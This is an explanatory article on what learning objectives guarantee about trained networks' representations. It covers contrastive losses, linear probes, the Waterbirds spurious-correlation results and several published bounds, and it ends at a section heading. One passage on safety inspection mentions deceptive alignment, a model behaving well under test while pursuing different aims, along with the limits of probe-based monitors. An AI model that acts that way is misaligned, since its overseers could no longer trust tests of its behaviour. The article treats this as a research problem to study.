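# What a Learning Objective Guarantees and What a Trained Network's Representations Encode

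## Objectives, representations and the claims made about them

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower a single number, the loss (or objective), which measures how badly the network does at some task on a body of data. Between input and output, the network computes intermediate vectors. Engineers often take these vectors from a network trained on one task and use them for another, and researchers examine them to find out how the network arrives at its outputs. The people who train a network choose the loss and the data, but not the vectors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the inner workings of networks, starts from the same idea, that designers specify how a model learns but leave open what it learns.

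Researchers study what a trained network's representations encode in two ways. Theorists prove guarantees about every network that meets certain conditions, usually including a low loss. Experimenters measure a particular trained network. Researchers need to state and check further assumptions to connect the two, because a guarantee may not apply to the network being studied and measurements of one network don't establish a general result about the loss.

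### An encoder, a head and a picture of a bird

A ResNet-50, a common image network, can be trained to sort photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. It turns each photograph $x$ into a list of 2,048 numbers, and its last layer turns that list into two scores, one per class. Everything up to the list is the encoder $f$, the list is the representation $f(x)$, and the last layer is the head $g$. The encoder and head together form the predictor $g \circ f$, which maps photographs to scores. The split is partly a matter of choice, since the encoder can end at an earlier layer, with the remaining layers counted as part of the head.

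With $m$ labelled photographs $(x_j, y_j)$, the training loss is an average over those photographs, and the population loss (or expected loss) is the same average over the whole distribution from which they came:

$$\hat L(f,g)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m \ell\big(g(f(x_j)),y_j\big),\qquad L(f,g)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(g(f(X)),Y)\big].$$

Here $\ell$ scores a single prediction, typically as the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the correct label. Training lowers $\hat L$, whereas many theorems are about $L$. Nobody can compute $L$ exactly, but a test set of new photographs gives an estimate.

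Labels are often scarce. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) describes the usual workaround, which is to train the encoder on unlabelled data with some other loss, then either adjust the whole encoder using the few available labels or keep it fixed and fit a small head on top. Sorting birds is then a downstream task, meaning one that uses the representation but that the encoder was not trained on.

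A probe is a small model that predicts a property from a frozen representation. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the linear version, which multiplies $f(x)$ by a matrix $B$ and picks the class with the highest score. Engineers fit such a probe to the downstream label to grade an encoder, and researchers fit one to some other property, such as whether the bird is in front of water or land, to find out whether the representation encodes it. *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) defines the linear-probe error of an encoder as the error of the best possible $B$ on the population. An experiment reports the error of a $B$ fitted to a finite sample, so the two errors can differ.

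### Three losses

Language models train on next-token cross-entropy, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given a context $s$, say "The food was", the encoder produces a vector $f(s)$ with $d$ entries. The head holds one vector $\phi_w$ for each token $w$ in the vocabulary and converts the inner products into probabilities:

$$p(w\mid s)=\frac{e^{f(s)^\top\phi_w}}{\sum_{w'}e^{f(s)^\top\phi_{w'}}},\qquad L_{\text{next}}(f,\Phi)=\mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{w\sim p^*(\cdot\mid s)}\big[-\log p(w\mid s)\big].$$

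The conversion on the left is the softmax, $\Phi$ stands for all the token vectors, and $p^*$ is the true distribution of the next token. A token the model gave probability one half adds $\log 2\approx 0.69$ to the loss, and one it gave probability one hundredth adds about 4.6. The loss cannot fall to zero on real text, because "delicious" and "bland" may both follow the same three words. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) sets out that, if the predictions are free to take any value, the loss reaches its minimum only when they equal $p^*$. Real models have far fewer dimensions than tokens, so the best encoder for fixed token vectors matches $p^*$ only in $d$ particular weighted sums of the token probabilities.

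Contrastive losses need neither labels nor a next token. They rely on augmentation, a random change to an input that ought to leave its subject intact. In SimCLR, an influential method for images, Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, cropped each photograph at random, distorted its colours and blurred it. Two augmented copies of one photograph form a positive pair $(x,x^+)$. A copy of $x$ and a copy of some other photograph form a negative pair $(x,x^-)$. The InfoNCE loss, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced, is in its SimCLR form

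$$L_{\text{NCE}}(f)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{e^{s(x,x^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(x,x^+)/\tau}+\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{s(x,x_i^-)/\tau}}\right],$$

where $s$ is now the cosine of the angle between two representations and the temperature $\tau$ is a constant that magnifies differences in similarity when it is small. This is cross-entropy again. The network has $K+1$ candidates in front of it and has to pick the true partner of $x$. If it cannot tell them apart, the loss is $\log(K+1)$. SimCLR takes its negatives from the same training batch, so a batch of 8,192 photographs gives each copy one partner and 16,382 negatives, and blind guessing costs about 9.7.

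Chen and colleagues trained SimCLR with a small extra network between the encoder and the loss, then discarded that network after training. The loss therefore acts on different vectors from the ones downstream tasks use, and a theorem about the vectors inside the loss does not automatically carry over. Claims about SimCLR also depend on its augmentations. When Chen and colleagues used only one kind of augmentation, the network could pick out positive pairs almost perfectly, but its representations were still poor. For cropping, they conjectured that crops of one photograph share a colour distribution, so a colour histogram is enough to match them. Such a histogram is close to what the literature calls a spurious solution, a representation with a low training loss that is useless for the downstream task. Increasing colour distortion from one eighth strength to full strength raised linear-probe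 accuracy on the ImageNet photograph collection from 59.6% to 63.2%. The same change lowered the accuracy of a network trained with labels by about a point, so stronger distortion did not improve image training in general.

The spectral contrastive loss of HaoChen and colleagues uses the same pairs without the logarithm:

$$L_{\text{spec}}(f)=-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)^\top f(x^-))^2\big].$$

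The left term falls as positive pairs get larger inner products. The right term, in which $x$ and $x^-$ are independent draws, is smallest when unrelated inputs have representations at right angles. The attraction of this form is that one can work out by hand what it aims at. Write $t$ for the inner product of two particular inputs $x$ and $x'$, $p_+(x,x')$ for the probability that they turn up as a positive pair, and $p(x)p(x')$ for the probability that they turn up together by chance. Their contribution to the loss is $-2p_+(x,x')\,t+p(x)p(x')\,t^2$, which is lowest at

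$$t=\frac{p_+(x,x')}{p(x)\,p(x')}.$$

Given enough dimensions, the ideal inner product equals the ratio of how often the two inputs occur as a pair to how often they would by chance. InfoNCE has nearly the same target. Van den Oord and colleagues showed that, if the scores can take any positive value, the best exponentiated score is proportional to this ratio. Neither formula refers to the downstream task. *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (Saunshi, Ash and colleagues, 2022) writes both losses in one notation and keeps the downstream error as a separate quantity. This separation is useful because any link between the losses and that error has to come from the augmentations, the labels and the kind of network.

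### From the network to the loss value, and back

Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, describes a labelled-data network by a short chain:

$$(f,g)\;\longrightarrow\; g\circ f\;\longrightarrow\; L(g\circ f).$$

The encoder and head determine the predictor, and the predictor determines the loss value. Each step loses information. Two bird classifiers can have the same loss even though one fails on ducks standing in grass and the other on blurred photographs. Different encoders can also lead to the same predictor. Suppose a photograph consists of a bird $U$ and a background $V$, and the label depends only on the bird. One encoder outputs $U$. Another outputs $(U,V)$, and its head multiplies $V$ by zero but otherwise matches the first head. The two networks agree on every photograph and therefore on any loss computed from their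 predictions, but only the second represents the background. Contrastive training has a similar chain, in which the table of similarities between inputs replaces the predictor.

Reasoning from right to left along the chain therefore requires outside information, such as a restriction on the architecture, knowledge of which solutions the training algorithm tends to find, or a direct measurement of the representation. Sevetlidis gives a simple case in which the head always maps different representations to different outputs. If the predictor's output does not depend on the background, the encoder's output cannot depend on it either. A linear head that reduces 2,048 numbers to two scores is unlikely to meet this demanding condition.

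### Four claims about one network

People who write about trained networks make at least four kinds of claim, and it is easy to slide from one to the next:

1. The loss is low.
2. A property is decodable, meaning that a probe of a stated kind can predict it from the representation.
3. The property has a certain geometry: it lies along a direction, say, or splits the representations into clusters.
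4. The network uses the property, meaning that a change to this information inside the network changes the output in the way its meaning predicts.

The property could be the background of the photograph, for example. Researchers have studied this case at length on Waterbirds, a dataset made by cutting out birds and pasting them onto scenes of water or land. In the training set, 4,555 birds appear on the matching background and 240 on the wrong one, so the background predicts the label correctly about 95% of the time.

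A low loss does not guarantee that the background can be decoded from the representation. An encoder that discarded everything except the bird could still classify well, and no probe could then recover the background. Trained networks seldom go that far. Sevetlidis trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, on Waterbirds in five ways, with ten random seeds each, and matched the results for validation performance. Test accuracy was between 87.7% and 89.0% for all five. A linear probe recovered the background with 88.7% accuracy after ordinary training and 82.1% when the representation had to pass through a narrow bottleneck; guessing would give 50%. The bottleneck network had, if anything, the lower loss. A probe can also score well on a property that the representation lacks. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports an experiment on synthetic text in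 which the representation did not contain the property, yet probe accuracy rose from about 50% as the property became more correlated with the main label. A background probe could likewise score well by using information about the bird.

Decodability also doesn't establish the geometry of the representations. The probe scored above 80% on both Sevetlidis's ordinary networks and the bottleneck networks, but the effective rank of the representations (roughly, the number of directions over which the vectors spread) was about 36 in the ordinary networks and about 2 in the bottleneck networks. A claim that the representations fill dozens of directions, one of them for the background, may be right about the ordinary networks but is certainly wrong about the bottleneck networks. Decodable information may also not be fully separable by flat boundaries. In a speech network, van den Oord and colleagues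 could identify the speech sound with 64.6% accuracy using a linear probe and 72.5% using a probe with one hidden layer, so the linear probe missed some of the information that was there.

People often go wrong by inferring which features a classifier uses from the geometry of its representations. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) took bird classifiers that relied on the background and retrained only the last layer, on a small set of images in which bird and background were unrelated. The encoder did not change, so the distances and angles between representations stayed the same, yet the new classifier relied mainly on the bird. The same geometry is therefore compatible with heavy use of the background and with very little.

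The original classifiers had clearly used the background, since their accuracy rose when it was removed. Kirichenko and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and scene. A ResNet-50 trained on the standard data scored 73.8% with the original backgrounds and 93.7% with plain grey ones. A network that had never seen a bird on a mismatched background in training scored 38.4% and 94%. Both networks had learned what a waterbird looks like, but the background still caused them to misclassify some birds. Greying out the background changes the input rather than the activations. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) comes closer to the definition of use. It replaced the outputs of ten internal components associated with location with their averages, and worst-group accuracy rose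 in every model tested.

These results do not extend to every image model. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) dropped Waterbirds from its vision tests because three widely used models, DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP, did not seem to pick up the correlation at all. The paper neither set out to study this nor explains it, so the finding is only a reason to test each model separately. Sevetlidis's small networks, from the same year, did show the old weakness, with worst-group accuracy of 59.0% after ordinary training. Among these networks, a less decodable background did not bring higher worst-group accuracy. One method cut probe accuracy to 85.5% and had worst-group accuracy of 54.5%, while another left probe accuracy at 89.3% and had worst-group accuracy of 63.1%. Those worst-group figures vary by 8 to 12 points between seeds, too much to rank the methods.

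### Why an inspector should keep them apart

The problem seen in Waterbirds, a toy dataset, has also occurred in medicine. Kirichenko and colleagues cite networks trained to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays that relied on metal tokens that differed between hospitals. An inspector who checked only the loss on scans from the same hospitals would have passed these networks. An inspector who fitted a probe for the hospital would probably have flagged them, but might just as readily have flagged a network whose head gave the tokens no weight.

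Safety inspection of language models faces the same difficulty, with more at stake. Barez and colleagues argue that behavioural tests are not robust to deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well under test while its real aims differ. This is much of the reason for examining a model's internals, and the easiest way to do that is to train a probe. But Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that the probe is trained separately from the original model, and that its accuracy has no bearing on whether the model uses the property in its own predictions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which interventions on the network or other methods must then confirm.

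Whether decodability is enough depends on the task. It is enough for a monitor that flags conversations when a property appears in the activations, provided the probe still works on conversations in deployment. But an engineer who wants to change the model's behaviour by removing a feature, or an investigator who wants to explain why the model behaved as it did, has to show that the network uses the feature they identified.

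## Reading a bound on a representation-learning loss

An engineer with a trained encoder can estimate its loss, but usually wants to know its error on a downstream task. A bound is an inequality relating the two. Before relying on one, the engineer has to work out which error it limits, which networks it covers, what it assumes about the data and how large its constants are. The published bounds for contrastive losses differ on all four points.

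### Pairs that share a hidden class

Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning*, proved a bound that much of the later theory either extends or disputes. (Later papers often cite it as Saunshi et al., 2019.) It rests on a model of where training pairs come from. Inputs belong to hidden classes, and class $c$ turns up with probability $q_c$. To make a positive pair, draw a class $c^+$, then draw $x$ and $x^+$ independently from that class. To make a negative, draw a second class $c^-$ with the same probabilities and draw $x^-$ from it. With one negative per pair, the loss is

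$$L_{\text{un}}(f)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(f(x)^\top(f(x^+)-f(x^-))\big)\Big],$$

where $\ell(v)$ is either the hinge loss $\max(0,1-v)$ or the logistic loss $\log_2(1+e^{-v})$. Both are convex, and both equal 1 at $v=0$.

The downstream task is to distinguish between two different classes in the same hidden set. The theorem concerns one head, the mean classifier, which stores the average representation $\mu_c$ of each class and picks the class whose average has the larger inner product with $f(x)$. $L_{\text{mean}}(f)$ is the loss of this head, averaged over pairs of classes.

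The proof takes two steps. Fix $x$ and the two classes, and let only $x^+$ and $x^-$ vary. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average, so putting the class means in place of the two samples can only lower the loss:

$$L_{\text{un}}(f)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(f(x)^\top(\mu_{c^+}-\mu_{c^-})\big)\Big].$$

Now separate the draws in which $c^+$ and $c^-$ are the same class from those in which they differ. Two independent draws coincide with probability $\tau=\sum_c q_c^2$ (the paper's symbol, unrelated to the temperature of InfoNCE). When they coincide, the means cancel and the loss is $\ell(0)=1$. When they differ, the expression is the mean classifier's own loss. Therefore

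$$L_{\text{un}}(f)\ge\tau+(1-\tau)\,L_{\text{mean}}(f),\qquad\text{so}\qquad L_{\text{mean}}(f)\le\frac{L_{\text{un}}(f)-\tau}{1-\tau}.$$

With ten equally likely classes, $\tau=10\times 0.1^2=0.1$, so a contrastive loss of 0.4 gives a bound of $(0.4-0.1)/0.9\approx 0.33$. Both versions of $\ell$ are at least 1 whenever the classifier picks the wrong class, so its error rate is also at most 33%, compared with 50% for guessing. The logistic version of $\ell$ uses base-2 logarithms, but most software uses natural logarithms. A loss of 0.4 in those units is 0.58 in base 2, which raises the bound to 0.53, no better than guessing.

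This error is an average over 45 pairs of classes. An average loss of one third can include fifteen pairs with a loss of 1, the value for an encoder that maps everything to zero. The average also does not limit the error of sorting inputs into all ten classes at once. Arora and colleagues tested both tasks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. A linear head on their contrastive representation had an average accuracy of 93.2% when choosing between two classes and an accuracy of 36.9% when choosing among all 100.

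The inequality holds for every encoder, trained or not. Anyone who can draw fresh pairs in the way the model describes can estimate $L_{\text{un}}$ on them and apply the inequality directly. The paper's main theorem starts from a finite training set, so it has an extra term. That term normally shrinks as the training set grows, and it increases with the Rademacher complexity of the class of networks, which measures how well they can fit random signs. The paper gives the term only up to an unspecified constant, so the theorem doesn't provide a numerical bound.

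A low contrastive loss implies a good mean classifier, but an encoder that suits the task perfectly may still have a high contrastive loss. Arora and colleagues construct an example with two classes and one input in each. One encoder separates the inputs perfectly along one direction but also gives them a component of size $r$ in another direction, and its loss grows at least in proportion to $r^2$. A second encoder maps both inputs to zero and has a loss of 1. For large $r$, minimizing the contrastive loss selects the second encoder, which cannot distinguish the classes.

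The model of the data is the hardest part to defend. In their controlled experiments, Arora and colleagues used class labels to draw the positive pairs, so the model held by construction. SimCLR uses two crops of one photograph, which share far more than a class. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (2024) argues that the model remains plausible if the hidden classes are narrow enough, such as a specific type of car. But HaoChen and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that two augmentations of a photograph are independent only once the photograph is fixed. Counting every photograph as its own class would satisfy this condition, but the bound would then apply to telling individual photographs apart, not to the tasks people use the representations for.

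### The graph of shared augmentations

HaoChen and colleagues replaced the independence assumption with a graph. Its vertices are all possible augmented images, and the edge between $x$ and $x'$ has weight $p_+(x,x')$, the probability that they form a positive pair. The edge between a crop of a husky and a crop of a cat has a weight close to zero. Images of two very different French bulldogs have no direct edge either, but a chain of other bulldog images can connect them if each image shares an augmentation with the next.

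Dividing each weight by $\sqrt{p(x)p(x')}$ gives a matrix $\bar A$ with eigenvalues $1=\gamma_1\ge\gamma_2\ge\dots\ge 0$. An eigenvector assigns a value to every image. If its eigenvalue is close to 1, the values change little along the edges, so the eigenvector separates groups of images with few edges between them. Up to a constant, the spectral contrastive loss is the squared distance between $\bar A$ and the matrix of suitably weighted inner products $f(x)^\top f(x')$. An encoder with $d$ dimensions therefore minimizes the loss by reproducing the $d$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, apart from changes a linear head can undo.

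As a toy case, suppose only four crops exist, two typical of waterbirds and two typical of landbirds. The two kinds of bird are equally common. A crop from a photograph is typical of the bird's own kind with probability 0.95, and is equally likely to be either of the two crops of its type. The eigenvalues are 1, 0.81, 0 and 0. The first eigenvector is constant, and the second is positive on the waterbird crops and negative on the landbird crops. An encoder captures the class if it has two dimensions, but nothing useful if it has only one.

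HaoChen and colleagues turn this into a bound as follows, in the simple case of two classes and $N$ equally likely crops. Let the vector $g$ hold the best possible guess for each crop, 1 for waterbird and 0 for landbird, and let $\alpha$ be the error of that guess. Let $g_\perp$ be the part of $g$ that lies outside the first $d$ eigenvectors, which no linear head can reach. Then

$$(1-\gamma_{d+1})\,\lVert g_\perp\rVert^2\;\le\;g^\top(I-\bar A)\,g\;=\;\frac N2\Pr\big[g(x)\ne g(x^+)\big]\;\le\;N\alpha.$$

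The middle expression counts the positive pairs that straddle the two classes, which are rare if $\alpha$ is small. Dividing by $N$ and by $1-\gamma_{d+1}$ shows that the best linear head has a mean squared error of at most $\alpha/(1-\gamma_{d+1})$. In the toy case, where $\alpha=0.05$, the bound with one dimension is $0.05/0.19\approx 0.26$, and the true error is 0.25. With two dimensions, the bound falls to 0.05 and the true error to zero.

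The general theorem replaces the eigenvalue with a more intuitive quantity. Split all the augmented images into $i$ groups and find the group with the largest share of its edge weight leading outside. The number $\rho_i$ is the smallest value to which any split can bring that share. For $r$ classes and $d\ge 2r$, the linear-probe error of an encoder $f^*$ that minimises the population loss satisfies

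$$\mathcal{E}(f^*)\le\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\rho_{\lfloor d/2\rfloor}^2}\right),$$

where $\tilde O$ hides a constant and logarithmic factors in $d$. The error is small if augmentations seldom blur the classes and if any split into $\lfloor d/2\rfloor$ groups has to cut through a well-connected one. A class may consist of several separate clusters, such as breeds of dog, as long as $d$ is more than twice the number of clusters. Stronger augmentation joins more images of the same class, which raises $\rho$, but past some point it also produces crops whose class nobody can tell, which raises $\alpha$.

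This bound demands more of the network than the inequality of Arora and colleagues does. It covers an encoder that reaches the minimum of the population loss, and it assumes that the architecture can represent one. For an encoder $\hat f$ that minimises the loss on $n$ unlabelled photographs, HaoChen and colleagues prove a bound with two terms, which holds with probability $1-\delta$:

$$\mathcal{E}(\hat f)\lesssim\frac{\alpha}{\rho^2}\log d+\frac{c\,d}{\Delta^2}\left(\mathcal{R}_{n/2}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{n}}+\delta\right).$$

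The left term comes from the data and the augmentations, and more training data does not remove it. The right term arises because the training set is finite. $\mathcal{R}_{n/2}$ is the Rademacher complexity, and $\Delta$ is the gap between the $\lfloor 3d/4\rfloor$-th and $d$-th eigenvalues. The factor $c$ is of order $(d\kappa+d\kappa^2+1)^2$ if no entry of a representation exceeds $\kappa$. For the 2,048 dimensions of a ResNet-50 and $\kappa=1$, $c\,d$ is about $3\times10^{10}$. Even if $\Delta$ takes its largest possible value, 1, and every hidden constant is 1, the right term would fall below 1 only with more than $10^{22}$ photographs. The bound therefore describes how the error scales with the dimension and the amount of data, but it gives no usable figure for a network of this size.

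We can estimate an upper bound on $\alpha$ by measuring the error of any classifier trained on labelled crops. The definition of $\rho$ doesn't involve labels, but nobody can compute $\rho$ from a training set, because two photographs in it almost never share an augmentation, so their graph is nearly empty. HaoChen and colleagues calculate $\rho$ only for idealised data, such as smooth clusters with Gaussian noise as the augmentation.

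### InfoNCE as a lower bound on shared information

A different way to read a contrastive loss leaves the downstream task out altogether. The mutual information between $x$ and $x^+$ is the average logarithm of the ratio that InfoNCE aims at:

$$I(x;x^+)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p_+(x,x^+)}{p(x)\,p(x^+)}\right].$$

It is zero if the two are independent, and it grows as one reveals more about the other. Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019), in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, discuss the standard inequality that connects it to the loss. If the network has to find the partner of $x$ among $N$ candidates, then

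$$I(x;x^+)\ge\log N-L_{\text{NCE}}(f).$$

The inequality holds for every encoder and does not assume hidden classes. A network that gives every candidate equal probability has a loss of $\log N$, so the inequality guarantees only that the information is at least zero. A perfect network has a loss of zero, so the guaranteed amount cannot exceed $\log N$. For 4,096 candidates, that limit is 8.3 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). If two crops share 20 nats, establishing this from the loss would require at least about 485 million candidates.

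A more serious problem than the ceiling is that high mutual information doesn't guarantee high accuracy. An invertible encoder keeps all the information in its input, however it rearranges it. Tschannen and colleagues tested such encoders on handwritten digits, with the top half of each image as $x$ and the bottom half as $x^+$. Their architecture was invertible for any setting of the weights, so the true mutual information was always at its maximum. Training on InfoNCE still raised the accuracy of a linear classifier above the roughly 85% it reached on raw pixels. When they trained the same architecture to make linear classification as hard as possible, accuracy fell below that of raw pixels.

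These were small experiments on simple images, but the point does not depend on them. Compressing an image into a PNG file also preserves all its information, as the paper remarks, and a linear classifier would probably do badly on the compressed file. *Learning deep representations by mutual information estimation and maximization* (2018), an earlier paper on training encoders this way, reported that maximising the information between the whole input and the representation was often not enough, and that using local regions of the image helped. Tschannen and colleagues also found that giving more capacity to the part of the network that scores pairs tightened the bound, but simpler scoring functions led to higher downstream accuracy. They attribute the success of these methods mainly to the architecture of the encoder and the form of the scoring function. A mutual-information bound is valid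 very widely, but mutual information does not determine how well a linear head will do.

### Later terms: shifted classes and internal discrepancy

The bound of Arora and colleagues assumes that the downstream classes look just as they did in pretraining. Alvandi and Rezaei (2025), in *Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization*, extend it to classes that have changed. Suppose that no class mean has moved by more than $\varepsilon$ and that no representation is longer than $R$. Moving the means then changes any difference between two scores by at most $2R\varepsilon$, so for the hinge loss a safe form of the bound is

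$$L'_{\text{mean}}(f)\le\frac{L_{\text{un}}(f)-\tau}{1-\tau}+2R\varepsilon,$$

where $L'_{\text{mean}}$ is the loss with the new means. In the case of ten classes, with $R=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the limit rises from 0.33 to 0.53.

The published theorem has the opposite sign. It subtracts the worst-case effect of the shift, so a larger shift would give a stronger guarantee, although the paper's text describes shift as a penalty. The subtraction is invalid because removing the largest possible value of an unknown term can push the bound below the true loss. The proof also still draws its inputs from the pretraining classes, so it covers a head built from shifted means but not a change in the inputs the head classifies.

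For a class that pretraining never included, Alvandi and Rezaei find the nearest weighted average of the pretraining class means and let the shift term grow with the distance to it. Neither this distance nor the shift of a known class is available without labels. They acknowledge that the shift can't be estimated exactly without labels and suggest clustering the representations instead. On CIFAR-10 photographs with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, accuracy fell as the estimated shift grew, both with true class means and with clusters, but they still had to match the clusters to the labelled classes. The experiment supports using the movement of class means to predict accuracy, but it doesn't test whether the bound holds.

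Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Discrepancy for Contrastive Learning*, go back to the assumption that HaoChen and colleagues rejected, that a positive pair has nothing in common but its class. They repeat the Jensen step but average $x^+$ only over the augmentations of $x$. The result is generally not the class mean, and they add a term for the difference:

$$\mathrm{Disc}(f)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big\lVert\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x^+)\mid x\big]-\mu_{y(x)}\Big\rVert,\qquad L_{\text{sup}}(f)\le L_{\text{con}}(f)+\eta\,\mathrm{Disc}(f).$$

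Here $y(x)$ is the class of $x$, $L_{\text{con}}$ is the contrastive loss, and $\eta$ limits how fast that loss can change as the representation of $x^+$ moves. For InfoNCE without a temperature, $\eta=R$. The left side is the loss of the mean classifier when it must pick the right class from a random sample of classes, which may include the right class more than once. If pairs share only their class, the discrepancy is zero.

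Wang and colleagues state that the bound requires no additional assumptions on the data. This is true of the inequality, which needs only bounded representations, one label per input and a loss that is convex and cannot change too quickly. But the bound guarantees a small error only if the discrepancy is small, and any reason to expect that must come from the data, the architecture or the training. For example, with one negative, a head that gives all classes the same score has a loss of $\log 2\approx 0.69$ nats. If $R=1$ and the contrastive loss is 0.4 nats, the bound doesn't guarantee a lower loss than that when the discrepancy exceeds 0.29.

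The term can't simply be dropped either. Wang and colleagues construct an encoder that represents each class by pairs of opposite vectors, so the mean of every class is zero. Its contrastive loss can be made arbitrarily close to the minimum, yet the mean classifier scores all classes equally. A trained linear head without a constant term would do little better, because reversing a vector reverses the ranking of the classes, so the head can classify at most one vector in each pair correctly.

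Computing the discrepancy requires labels because its definition includes the class means. Wang and colleagues bound it in terms of the average distance between the two members of a positive pair and the average distance from a representation to its class mean. Only the second requires labels, and Wang and colleagues propose a label-free substitute for it, the relaxed k-means loss. This loss sums the distances between all pairs of representations, capping each distance at a threshold. Adding it to InfoNCE during training improved linear-probe accuracy, most clearly on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

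The substitute is much less useful for calculating the bound's value. Suppose ten classes of equal size lie further apart than the threshold, as one would hope. The inequality that connects the substitute to the distance from the class mean then gives a limit of at least $18R$, although no two representations of length at most $R$ can be more than $2R$ apart. A sharper version subtracts the contribution of pairs from different classes, but checking that those classes lie far enough apart again requires labels. An engineer with enough labels to compute class means can fit a probe and measure the error directly, so the discrepancy is more useful for explaining an error than for predicting one.

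### Questions to put to a bound

1. Which error does it limit, for which head, and averaged over which tasks?
2. Does it hold for every encoder, or only for one that minimises the loss? Does the loss act on the same vectors that the downstream task will use?
3. How does it assume that training pairs arise, and did the pairs in this training run arise that way?
4. In which units does it measure the loss, and which constants does it leave unspecified?
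5. Which of its terms can be computed from unlabelled data, and which need downstream labels?
6. With the actual numbers filled in, is the limit lower than the error of guessing?

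## Checking whether a bound applies to a trained network

A bound on error is vacuous if it is no lower than the error from guessing. Saunshi and colleagues (2022) studied inductive biases, the tendencies of an architecture or training algorithm to favour some solutions over others. They proved that a whole family of bounds is vacuous when augmented copies of different inputs never coincide.

### Fifty coordinates, ten of which matter

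An input is a list of $D$ coordinates, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, so it is a corner of a $D$-dimensional cube. Its label is the sign of a weighted sum of the first $k$ coordinates. The augmentation keeps those $k$ coordinates fixed and multiplies all the others by the same random number $s$ between 0 and 1. This looks ideal because it changes only the coordinates that don't affect the label.

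Shrinking $-1$ to $-0.3$ does not change its sign, so an encoder that can compute signs recovers the original input exactly. Suppose $D=50$, $k=10$, and an encoder that uses only the first ten coordinates allows perfect classification. A second encoder can process the signs of coordinates 11 to 20 in the same way. These signs are as random and as stable under augmentation as those of the first ten, so the contrastive loss is the same. But they are unrelated to the label, so even the best head does no better than chance.

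Saunshi and colleagues compared two such encoders, both of which reach the minimum loss, with three they trained on 50,000 inputs. The MLP is a small network with one hidden layer, Adam is a standard training algorithm, and weight decay is a penalty on large weights.

| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Accuracy of a linear head |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect minimiser | 4.939 | 100% |
| Spurious minimiser | 4.939 | 50% |
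| MLP, Adam | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| MLP, Adam and weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear encoder | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The linear encoder has the highest loss of the three trained encoders, but it is the most accurate. It cannot compute a sign, so if its output depends on coordinate 30, two copies of an input get different representations when that coordinate shrinks by different amounts. The correlation between two copies is 1 for each of the first ten coordinates and only $3/4$ for each of the others, so lowering the loss pushes a linear encoder towards the first ten. An MLP can approximate the sign, which shrinking doesn't change, and this makes the other forty coordinates nearly as good for matching copies. The MLP can therefore lower its loss with information that is useless for predicting the label.

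Factors other than architecture also affect accuracy. The two MLPs have nearly the same loss, but their accuracies differ by 15 points, well outside the uncertainty of 4 to 5 points on each. The 89.5% is somewhat inflated because Saunshi and colleagues chose the weight decay strength based on downstream accuracy.

### Shuffling the representations

The same failure occurs far more generally. Suppose there are $N$ equally likely inputs, half in each class, and the augmentations are disjoint, meaning that no augmented copy could have come from more than one input. Take any encoder with $d$ dimensions.

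1. Give all copies of an input the same vector, the average of their representations. The loss is convex in the inner products, so by Jensen's inequality this cannot raise it.
2. The loss now depends only on the $N$ vectors, and every pair of inputs counts equally. Shuffling the vectors among the inputs therefore leaves the loss unchanged.
3. Count the possible labellings. With a million inputs, there are about $10^{301{,}000}$ ways to put half of them in each class. A linear head on a million fixed vectors in 128 dimensions can produce at most about $10^{768}$ labellings.

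Most labellings are therefore far from anything a linear head can produce, so some shuffle must ruin the classification. The resulting encoder has a loss no higher than the original and an error of at least

$$\frac12-O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d\log N}{N}}\right).$$

With the constants from the proof, this is 47% for a million inputs and 128 dimensions. Many methods, including SimCLR, compare vectors of unit length, and averaging would not preserve that length. For these methods, Saunshi and colleagues swap whole sets of copies between inputs instead of averaging. The swap works if the same random crop and colour change can apply to any photograph, as in most image pipelines.

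A bound must also hold for the shuffled encoder if it depends only on the data, the augmentations, the number of dimensions and the value of the loss, and doesn't fall as the loss rises. Such a bound is therefore at least 47% in this example. The bound of HaoChen and colleagues is of this kind. With disjoint augmentations, their graph splits into $N$ separate pieces, so its largest $N$ eigenvalues all equal 1, and the bound divides by zero whenever $d<N$. The 47% minimum doesn't apply to the bound of Wang and colleagues, because its discrepancy term depends on the encoder and will generally grow when the vectors are shuffled.

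The lemma proves that a bad encoder exists. It gives no reason to think that training finds one.

### A guarantee for a restricted encoder

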